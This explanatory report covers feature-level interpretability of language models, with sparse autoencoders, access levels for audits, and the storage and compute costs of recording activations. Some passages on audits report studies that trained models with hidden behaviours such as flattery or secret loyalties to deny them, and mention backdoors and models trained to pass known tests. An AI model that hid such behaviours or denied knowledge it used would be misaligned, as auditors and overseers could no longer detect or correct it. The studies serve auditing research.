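# Access, compute and cost limits on feature-level interpretation of deployed frontier models

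## What feature-level interpretation is and what it needs from a model

Feature-level interpretation is a way of studying what happens inside a large language model. Researchers break each vector of numbers that the model computes while processing text into a few features, which people can often label with a meaning such as "Chinese text" or "refusal phrasing". They usually do this with a second, much simpler network that learns the features from the model's vectors. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model's internal computations relate to its behaviour.

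*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a case in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the model's features by how strongly each was active on the faulty answer and found a highly active one, number 6159, associated with Chinese text. When they suppressed it during generation, the Chinese disappeared and the English answer remained. The repair was quick, but the team first needed a labelled set of features for that model.

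### How a transformer produces activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector whose length is fixed for the model. This vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately, transforms the result. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

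m = h + Attention(h)

h′ = m + MLP(m)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h′ is the one that leaves it (the formulas omit a rescaling step called normalisation). Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that attention heads and MLPs have added up to that point.

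An activation is the vector at one place in the network for one token. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in *Qwen-Scope*, has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 unlabeled numbers, so each token produces 36 vectors of that size, plus others inside the attention heads and MLPs.

### Why single neurons were not enough

Some neurons, which are single numbers inside an MLP, stand for one concept, as researchers had hoped all of them would. Many others respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer can learn very little from a high value on it.

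The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If most concepts are absent from most tokens, a network can represent many more concepts than it has dimensions by using a separate direction for each, with a little interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

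Superposition is still a hypothesis about real models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token from four equally likely features that never occur together. If the neuron responds to one feature only, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The mixed neuron has the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. Neurons may also be more interpretable than this history suggests.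 *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as interpretable as those of learned features, though its weaker ones remain mixed.

The case for learned features holds as long as some meaningful directions in activation space do not line up with single neurons, whether or not this is settled.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

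A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from examples. It describes an activation by a few active features and then rebuilds the activation from that description. The Qwen team used the TopK form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had applied to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The activation is x, and b is a learned offset that the network subtracts at the start and restores at the end. The encoder E is a matrix with one row per feature, and multiplying by it gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so z is a long list that is almost entirely zeros. The decoder D has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of k directions plus the offset. Training adjusts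 E, D and b to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

A dictionary is the full set of features for one place in one model, and its size is the number of features. For each layer of Qwen3-8B, the Qwen team trained dictionaries of about 65,000 features, which is sixteen times the length of the activation. They set k to 50 or 100, so each token activates fewer than two in every thousand features.

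Recovering 65,000 unknown values from 4,096 known ones would ordinarily have infinitely many solutions. A small k makes the problem solvable by requiring almost all the values to be zero, which narrows the solutions down. Classical dictionary-learning methods run a separate search for every vector, which is too slow for the amount of data language models produce, whereas the encoder needs only one multiplication. Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity by adding a penalty on the size of the feature values to the loss. TopK avoids the distortion this causes, since the penalty pulls all the values towards zero, even those of features that are clearly present.

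However, the reconstruction loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features and k = 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly and reveal no structure. A low loss shows that the dictionary compresses the activations well, but researchers have to label and test its features to find out whether they mean anything.

A transcoder works like an SAE, except that it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the input. The layer is usually an MLP. If x is the MLP's input and y its output, the transcoder encodes x into a few active features, decodes them into a prediction ŷ, and is trained to minimize ‖y − ŷ‖².

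Transcoders let researchers study how a model computes a feature as well as whether the feature is present. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one, on the same token, is the product of two numbers. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text. The second measures how well the earlier feature's decoder direction matches the later feature's encoder direction, and it depends only on the trained weights. For example, a researcher can use an SAE to see that a Chinese-language feature is active on a token. Transcoders at several layers would also let the researcher ask which earlier features raise it, and whether that connection exists for every input or only mattered for this one.

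### The work in order

The first step is to choose a model and a place in it. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The Qwen team trained a separate dictionary for every layer. Each dictionary is tied to its layer, so feature 6159 in one layer's dictionary has no connection with feature 6159 in the next.

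Researchers then run a large body of text through the model and store each token's activation at the chosen place. The text limits what the dictionary can contain. If it included no Chinese, for example, training would be unlikely to produce a feature for Chinese. The Qwen team sampled from its in-house pretraining data, which outsiders do not have. The team also discarded activations of extreme magnitude, which appeared mostly on the first token of a sequence and made training unstable.

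Training the dictionary on these activations yields tens of thousands of numbered but unnamed directions. Labelling can start from a concept or from a feature. To find a Chinese-language feature, the Qwen team computed each feature's average activation on Chinese text, subtracted its average on all other languages, and took the features with the largest difference. Starting from a feature, researchers can collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a strong language model to describe what they share. This works for very large dictionaries, but the labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" scored high for it in an automated test.

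Because a label rests on correlation, researchers test it by changing the model's activations and letting the computation continue:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. A negative α suppresses the feature, as in the language-mixing repair, and a positive α amplifies it.

Besides repairing a single answer, the Qwen team ran a more systematic test. They aligned many faulty answers at the first Chinese token and tracked the encoder's score for the Chinese-language feature. In all five models they examined, the score rose over the preceding tokens and peaked at the switch. They then subtracted the feature's direction from the residual stream at the token just before the switch. Fewer answers switched to Chinese, and stronger subtraction had a larger effect. Subtracting the feature for an irrelevant language changed almost nothing.

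Barez and colleagues list three properties to check in such tests. A feature is necessary if removing it removes the behaviour, sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour, and specific if its effect is only what the label describes. The Qwen experiment is good evidence of necessity and some evidence of specificity. It did not test sufficiency, which would require amplifying the feature in an ordinary English answer and checking whether Chinese appears. The team also intervened at the final layer, immediately before the model picks a token, so the result is better evidence of what pushes the output into Chinese than of what triggered the switch earlier in the network.

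Language is also a favourable case. Barez and colleagues report that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, and that the frequent, clear-cut features are the most stable. A feature for deception would probably be rarer and harder to label than one for Chinese text, which is frequent and easy to recognise.

Researchers also test the dictionary as a whole by replacing the activation with its rebuilt version during a run and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The dictionary had failed to rebuild much of what the model used.

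### Why the deployed version matters

A deployed frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, in the version its developer serves to users. Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, and may update it again later. Each stage changes the weights and therefore the activations. A dictionary is fitted to the activations of one particular set of weights, often the base model's. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, trained dictionaries on the base version for six of its seven models.

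The evidence is mixed on how well a dictionary still works after such changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) further trained the instruction-tuned version of Google's small Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, then passed activations from before and after through the same unchanged SAEs. The cosine similarity of the raw activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed at 0.96 or higher, but the feature activations changed much more. In the largest dictionary, after 2,000 training examples on a sentence-inference task, their similarity was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22 of 26. Some of that gap may come from the SAE's thresholds, since a small shift in an activation can switch a feature on or off, and the study covers only one very small model.

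In other studies, SAEs trained on one version of a model largely kept working on another. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens, and found them nearly interchangeable inside the tuned model except at the deepest layer. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to post-trained versions. An SAE can also remain usable after compression, which matters if a developer shrinks a model before serving it. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an existing SAE left 1.1% of the variation in Gemma 3 1B's activations unexplained before pruning and 2.4% after one method removed half the weights. A cruder method raised the figure to 7.7%.

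A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well on average but still lose accuracy on features that post-training shaped. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for a Gemma model with copies further trained on chat data. The two performed about equally overall. However, the chat versions' reconstruction of the direction that governs refusal of harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, against 0.86 for the base versions. Refusal is largely a product of post-training, and it is the sort of behaviour safety researchers would want to examine. Researchers therefore need the deployed model's own activations to check whether an older dictionary still works for a given feature.

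Access, storage and compute all constrain this procedure on a deployed frontier model. Researchers must be able to read the model's activations and, for the tests, change them in the middle of a computation, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Storage is a constraint because every token of text becomes a long vector at each place under study, and a dictionary needs a great many tokens. Researchers also need compute to run the model over all that text, train the dictionaries, and label and test their features.

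## Which kind of model access each step requires

A researcher could not get past the first step of repeating the Chinese-language repair on a commercial model, because the developer provides the model's answer but not the vectors used to produce it. How much of the procedure an outsider can carry out depends on how much access to the model's internals the developer gives them.

### From black-box to white-box access

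Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access into levels, partly with terms from software testing:

- Black-box access lets a person send inputs and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, or some of its activations.
- De facto white-box access lets a person run any analysis on the model indirectly, without being able to copy its parameters. A developer could, for instance, run a researcher's code on its own servers and send back the results.
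- White-box access covers the whole model: its weights, its activations, its gradients (which measure how much a small change in one internal number would change a later one), and the ability to train it further.

"Outside-the-box" access means access to training data, documentation and internal test results. It can help researchers choose the text for training a dictionary, but it doesn't show them the model's computation.

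Grey-box access is loosely defined. Casper and colleagues say it can include activations, but their overview of techniques lists mechanistic interpretability as requiring at least de facto white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more clearly, classifying viewing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. Under that definition, feature-level work needs grey-box access at first, to read activations, and white-box access later, to overwrite them.

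### The argument against black-box audits

In an audit, outsiders examine an AI system for risks. Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but not that it is absent, because there are far too many possible inputs. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The results can also mislead, because a system may pass a statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased, and a developer that knows the test can train the system to pass it.

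Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. With black-box access, an auditor can compare the answers given to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but even a thousand matching answers don't rule out a difference in the next one. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can distinguish the two groups using the model's activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if it can't, this is stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers to the user's politics. This result would probably be rare, since a capable model is likely to represent something the user has just said. If the classifier can distinguish the groups, the auditor would have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes to find out whether the model uses that information.

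While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It was also about source code, which reveals little about a trained network because most of what the network has learned is in its weights.

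Later experiments raise a more serious objection. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings of plain text for the target to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. One white-box method, which steered the model towards honesty, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

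In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues reached a milder version of the same result. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. SAEs consistently helped an auditing model guess the secret, but the best technique in every setting was to write the first words of the trained model's reply and let it continue, which requires only black-box access.

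These experiments do not refute Casper and colleagues, since an auditor with white-box access can run every black-box test as well. They do suggest that the extra access is worth less for finding hidden behaviours than the 2024 argument implied. Three details of the experiments limit how far this goes:

- Sheshadri and colleagues used existing SAEs from the company Goodfire on all their altered models, and an older dictionary can lose accuracy on what later training has changed.
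- Their agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes had useful evidence and failed to turn it into a correct guess.
- The winning black-box tools need more than an ordinary chat interface. Cywiński and colleagues note that having a model continue a half-written user message, for example, is a non-standard permission.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) provides evidence for white-box audits. It reports that changing a model's activations often revealed substantial bias where a black-box test had shown little. A different black-box test then confirmed that the bias was real, so better-chosen inputs might have found it too.

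Feature-level interpretation needs internal access whichever tools win at auditing, because activations are its raw material.

### What each step needs

Each step of the work has a lowest level of access that is enough for it:

| Step | Minimum access | What the researcher must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Grey-box | Receive the vector for each token at a chosen place in the model |
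| Collecting activations in bulk | Grey-box with large exports, or de facto white-box | Receive or process those vectors for a very large body of text |
| Replacing an activation by its reconstruction | De facto white-box | Overwrite the vector during a run and measure the effect on predictions |
| Steering a feature | De facto white-box, or a steering control supplied by the developer | Add a chosen direction to the vector during a run |
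| Computing gradients for attribution | De facto white-box | Run the calculation backwards from an output to the activations |
| Comparing two versions of a model | Grey-box access to both | Run the same text through both and read the same place |

**Reading activations** is enough to look up which features of an existing dictionary are active on a piece of text. Sheshadri and colleagues did this at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B on 50 general prompts, listing the 50 strongest features for each token. An interface that returned only the last layer's activations would not have worked, because each dictionary is specific to one layer.

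**Collecting activations in bulk** requires the same permission on a much larger scale. A developer could let researchers inspect activations from a few hundred prompts but still set a usage limit far below what training a dictionary requires. The developer could avoid exporting the activations by letting researchers train the dictionary on the developer's machines, but this is de facto white-box access because the researchers' code then runs alongside the model.

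**Replacing an activation with its reconstruction** requires overwriting the activation partway through a run. This test showed how much the GPT-4 dictionary had lost. Someone who can only read activations can calculate the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², but can't tell whether the missing part affects the model's output.

**Steering a feature** is a simpler intervention, because the researcher adds a fixed vector αd and doesn't need to see the activation first. A developer could therefore let users steer by picking a feature from a list and setting its strength. That would be enough to test the developer's own labels. A careful test also compares the feature with other directions, such as random ones of the same length, so researchers must be able to submit their own vectors.

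**Computing gradients** makes attribution affordable. Attribution asks which features pushed the model towards a particular output, and the direct method is to remove each active feature in turn and run the model again. With 100 active features on each of 1,000 tokens, this takes 100,000 runs for one layer. Gradients give an estimate for all of them at once:

effect of feature i ≈ zᵢ (dᵢ · ∇ₓm)

Here m is the result of interest, such as the model's preference for a Chinese token over an English one. The gradient ∇ₓm measures how m responds to a small change in each number of the activation x, zᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its direction. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token and layer. The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, so researchers usually check the largest effects by removing those features. An outsider without access to gradients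 can approximate them from many queries, which Casper and colleagues describe as an inefficient version of the white-box calculation.

**Comparing two versions of a model** shows whether post-training changed a feature or whether an old dictionary still works. Charnock and colleagues list querying a model's earlier versions as black-box access, but that only lets researchers compare answers. To compare features, researchers need activations from both versions on the same text. Both versions also have to stay available, which is a problem when a developer replaces a model with an update.

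No step requires a copy of the parameters. According to the overview by Casper and colleagues, de facto white-box access allows everything that white-box access does except copying the parameters. A developer could therefore make every step possible without giving anyone a copy.

### What commercial interfaces return in 2026

Developers sell access to their models mainly through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs return text and, in some cases, two other kinds of output.

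Many current models write out a chain of thought, a long working text, before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose this raw text but can provide a summary. Customers can also get an encrypted copy to send back with their next request. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, states that customers receive either a summary written by a different model or nothing. No setting returns the original text. On several recent models, Anthropic may also refuse a request to repeat the reasoning in the answer.

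Customers can also get token probabilities from some models. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that a customer could request the log-probability of each output token and of up to five likely alternatives. OpenAI still lists log-probabilities among the extra outputs that a request can include, along with items such as search results and encrypted reasoning, but the list does not include activations. Support for log-probabilities has become inconsistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. If that restriction still applies, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra would return no token probabilities, because customers cannot switch off its reasoning.

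Training a dictionary on an inner layer requires that layer's activations, which are both the input and the reconstruction target. Text, including a raw or summarised chain of thought, records only output tokens. Token probabilities are closer to what is needed because the model computes them directly from the last layer's activation, but five or six probabilities can't replace a vector of several thousand numbers. Even the full list of probabilities would describe only the last layer, and many different activation patterns in the middle of the network can produce the same probabilities.

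An outsider could feed the commercial model's answers into an open-weight model and record its activations. A feature dictionary trained on those activations would describe how the open-weight model processes the answers, which may differ from how the commercial model produced them.

Some APIs also let customers train a hosted model further on their own data. This changes the model's weights, but the customer can only query the resulting model.

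### Why developers withhold internals

Developers have four main reasons for withholding activations. The strength of each reason depends on whether the developer releases raw activations, releases only feature activations, or lets researchers run their analyses on its own machines.

The most technical concern is that outsiders could steal or reconstruct a model's parameters. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders can infer details such as the length of a model's activation vectors from log-probabilities alone, and access to activations and gradients could help them recover some of its parameters. The risk depends on what the company shares. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small part of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous, but some products of weights and activations might allow reconstruction.

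The concern therefore applies most clearly to raw activations. It is weaker for feature activations, but only while the developer keeps the dictionary private, because anyone with the decoder can multiply the feature activations by it to approximate the original activation vector. When analyses run on the developer's machines, the parameters stay there, though the developer still has to check that a researcher's code doesn't copy them into its results.

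**Imitation by competitors** is a commercial concern. A rival can already train a model on another model's answers, and raw activations would give it a much more detailed target to copy. Anthropic says it summarises Claude's reasoning to prevent misuse, and that reason would apply more strongly to activations. Feature activations contain less to copy, although a labelled dictionary could show a rival which distinctions the model has learned. If only results leave the developer's machines, the main remaining risk is that researchers pass on what they remember. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

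**Users' privacy** depends more on which text is analysed than on the form of access. If researchers supply public text, the activations contain nothing about the developer's customers, but activations from real conversations contain much of what people wrote. Sharing feature activations instead would not remove this risk, since an active feature labelled as a medical condition can be as sensitive as the sentence that activated it. The developer could reduce the risk by running the analysis itself and releasing only averages over many conversations.

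**Engineering effort** is lowest for exporting raw activations, which is also the option with the most security risk. The developer has to save and send data that its systems normally discard. To offer feature activations, it also has to train a dictionary and keep it up to date with the model. Letting outsiders run their own analyses safely takes the most work, including isolated machines, checks on code and results, and staff to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may lack people with the right experience, or may need them elsewhere. Casper and colleagues described designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure API as an open research problem. They discuss a proposal to have researchers develop an analysis on a mock version of the model and run only the finished code on the real one.

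Sharing only feature activations is a safer compromise for the developer, but it leaves researchers dependent on the developer's dictionary. The developer chooses the layer, the training text and the number of features, and outsiders can't measure what the reconstruction leaves out. Running analyses on the developer's machines addresses the first three concerns better and allows every step in the table, but it requires more staff and engineering work.

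Developers may also limit access for a reason that no safeguard addresses. Casper and colleagues observe that deeper audits could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or create legal liability. As of 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that companies still often restricted evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought included.

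### Missing permission and missing budget

Anyone who downloads the parameters of an open-weight model has full white-box access and can carry out every step in the table without further permission. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software that runs the company's open-weight gpt-oss models can return their raw chain of thought, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this in the same interface for the time being. A researcher running gpt-oss can also read and change its activations.

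Even with open weights, cost remains a limit. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and storing activations and training SAEs require further resources. Cywiński and colleagues built all their test models on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, open models for which other people had already published SAEs. They were free to study any open model, but this choice spared them the expense of training new SAEs.

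Outsiders usually lack both permission and budget to study a deployed frontier model with closed weights. A university, a funder or a public computing centre can pay for compute, but access is up to the developer unless a law requires it. Even with access, someone still has to pay to run a very large model over all the text needed for a dictionary.

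## Collecting and storing activations

To train a dictionary, researchers usually save activations that the model's software would otherwise discard. The space they need is the product of four numbers:

storage in bytes = tokens × width × bytes per number × places

The width is the length of one activation vector.

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion parameters, makes a good worked example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the developer's published description, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168. In Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company describes saving one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. At two bytes per number, the raw size is:

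3,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 × 1 ≈ 43,000,000,000,000 bytes

That is 43 terabytes (TB). Goodfire reports about 33 TB on disk, which would be consistent with compression saving roughly a quarter. The text itself takes up only 12 gigabytes. The model's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so four bytes are enough to identify each of the 3 billion tokens in the text, while the vector each one produces takes up 14,336 bytes.

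Recording the residual stream after all 61 layers would increase the raw size to 2.6 petabytes (PB), or 2,600 terabytes. The same compression would only reduce this to 2 PB.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. Kimi K3, a later model for which Moonshot AI lists 2.8 trillion parameters, has the same width of 7,168, so storing activations from one layer would again take 43 TB, and storing them from all 93 layers would take 4 PB. Both models are mixtures of experts. Each layer holds hundreds of small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Adding experts increases the number of parameters without lengthening the activations.

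Storage can depend more on the number of tokens than on the size of the model. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) reports that the company's 2023 study of a one-layer model used 100 TB of training data, more than twice the raw size of the Kimi data. The study had 100 billion activations of only one kilobyte each, which is consistent with 512 neurons at two bytes each.

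### How Goodfire recorded a trillion-parameter model

At 100 tokens a second, reading 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Goodfire therefore built its system on an inference server, software that runs a model for many users at once. It modified a copy of the open-source server SGLang, because the original could not save activations together with a record of the text they came from.

The modified server only read existing text, which is faster than generating it because the model can process many tokens at once. During generation, the model has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the GPUs (the processors that run the model) spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so reading a finished answer gives essentially the same activations as writing it. Researchers who want activations from the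 model's own answers can generate the answers first and then feed them back in. The collection times below don't include the time needed to generate those answers.

Goodfire split Kimi K2 Thinking across eight GPUs, each holding a slice of every layer's weights. In the middle of a layer, each GPU has only a partial result, and saving those would have meant reassembling them later. So the engineers saved the residual stream just after the MLP added its output, when the server had already combined the partial results into a complete vector.

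The next problem was moving the vectors out of GPU memory. If the model had to stop while each batch travelled to the disk, the speed of the server would be lost. Goodfire separated the work into three stages that run at their own pace:

- The GPU copies the activation into a reserved area of its own memory, which is very fast, and carries on with the model's computation. It also adds a small record to a queue, noting where the copy is and which text it belongs to.
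- A separate process on the ordinary processor (the CPU) waits for a signal that the copy is complete, then transfers it to the computer's main memory.
- Another CPU process compresses the activations and writes them to disk in large batches.

That last process also has to match each activation to its token. To keep the GPUs busy, the server joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list, and it cuts long texts into chunks that it processes separately. One document's activations can therefore arrive in several pieces, mixed with those of other documents. The writing process uses the recorded lengths to split the list back into texts. It then finds each token's place in the original document by adding the token's position within its chunk to the chunk's starting position.

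An autoencoder could learn from activations without these records, but researchers could not label a feature by looking up the passages that activate it.

Goodfire measured 14,000 tokens a second on one node, a machine with eight GPUs. Ten nodes would process 140,000 tokens a second and finish in about six hours:

3,000,000,000 ÷ 140,000 ≈ 21,400 seconds ≈ 5.95 hours

5.95 hours × 80 GPUs ≈ 476 GPU-hours

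Collecting the activations on ten nodes took 476 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). A single node would use the same number of GPU-hours but take two and a half days. According to Goodfire, a simpler approach on the same ten nodes would take closer to a week, or roughly 13,000 GPU-hours. Most of the saving therefore came from engineering, and a research group without inference-server expertise would pay far more for the same data.

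The company trained an autoencoder on the result and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought during generation, all at one layer.

### Tools for other researchers

Until recently, anyone who wanted to repeat this had to modify an inference server themselves or use slower research software. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) stated in March that vLLM, one of the two leading open-source inference servers along with SGLang, did not support reading or changing a model's activations. Several groups have since released add-ons for vLLM.

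In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released vLLM-Lens, a tool for saving activations from models running on vLLM. Its developers compared it with older tools by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on a single GPU and saving one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models. It was also 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, both interpretability libraries. Saving the activations made vLLM only about 20% slower than running it without saving them.

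These ratios probably overstate vLLM-Lens's advantage somewhat, because AISI ran the comparison on the same computing cluster for which it had optimised the tool. In a provisional test, a newer version of nnsight, then still in development, was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four.

The multi-node timings are more relevant to frontier models. The developers ran three lie-detection probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, over 371 role-playing samples. They used nodes with four H100 GPUs each:

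| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

The last column multiplies the time by the number of GPUs. This test would take little more than one GPU-hour on a trillion-parameter model, but a researcher would need 16 GPUs at once to hold the model. For small experiments on very large models, getting the hardware together is therefore a bigger obstacle than the length of the run.

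vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. It suits steering, probes and SAEs trained on that stream, but a transcoder needs an MLP's input and output, so researchers would have to extend the tool first. It also returns activations to the user along with each answer, and its developers tested it on hundreds or thousands of texts. Nothing in those tests shows how it would handle billions of tokens.

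Two other tools give access to more points inside the layers. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents software that can read and write activations at 34 places in a model. Its developer measured more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* describes an add-on that captures attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream. Like Goodfire's system, DMI copies activations into a reserved part of GPU memory and empties it in the background. It also works with CUDA graphs, which are pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations that speed up text generation. Goodfire did not use them because it only needed to read.

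### What a full suite takes

Tracing how a model computes something usually requires dictionaries at many layers. The largest published suites of dictionaries are those Google DeepMind trained for its open-weight Gemma models.

For the first suite, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, recorded three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They stored each number in four bytes. For 8 billion tokens, one place in the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes (TiB, a unit about 10% larger than a terabyte). With 42 layers and three places in each, the 9B model alone needed roughly:

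42 × 3 × 100 TiB = 12,600 TiB ≈ 12.3 PiB

Adding the 2B model brought the figure to about 17 pebibytes (PiB). Longer training runs of 16 billion tokens, some layers of the 27B model and spare tokens raised the total to about 20 PiB, or 22.5 PB. Google DeepMind (2024) compared this to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

The second suite needed about five times as much, a total of approximately 110 PB according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The technical paper of the same name (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first suite had covered only three layers of its 27B model. The team also adapted the dictionaries to the chat versions of all five models, which required a further set of activations from conversations in which those models had written the replies.

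The 110 PB of Gemma 3 data is more than 2,500 times the raw size of Goodfire's data, although the largest Gemma 3 model is less than a thirtieth the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. The Gemma 3 data is larger because it covers several models and many more recording points, and probably also because it covers more tokens and uses more bytes per number.

Applying the first suite's recipe to every layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a frontier-sized model, would produce 42 PB of activations. This assumes 8 billion tokens, four bytes per number and three recording points in each of 61 layers, all as wide as the residual stream. Processing the text would take only about 1,270 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed, because a single pass through the model produces the activations for every layer. Moving the data would be much harder. Before compression, each node would produce 73 gigabytes a second, compared with about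 0.2 in Goodfire's one-layer run. An ordinary machine's disks could not keep up, so researchers would have to run the model more slowly or record a few layers at a time, processing the text again for each group.

### Storing activations or generating them during training

Researchers can avoid storing activations by running the model while they train the autoencoder and discarding each activation after use. But they then have to run the model again for every new dictionary.

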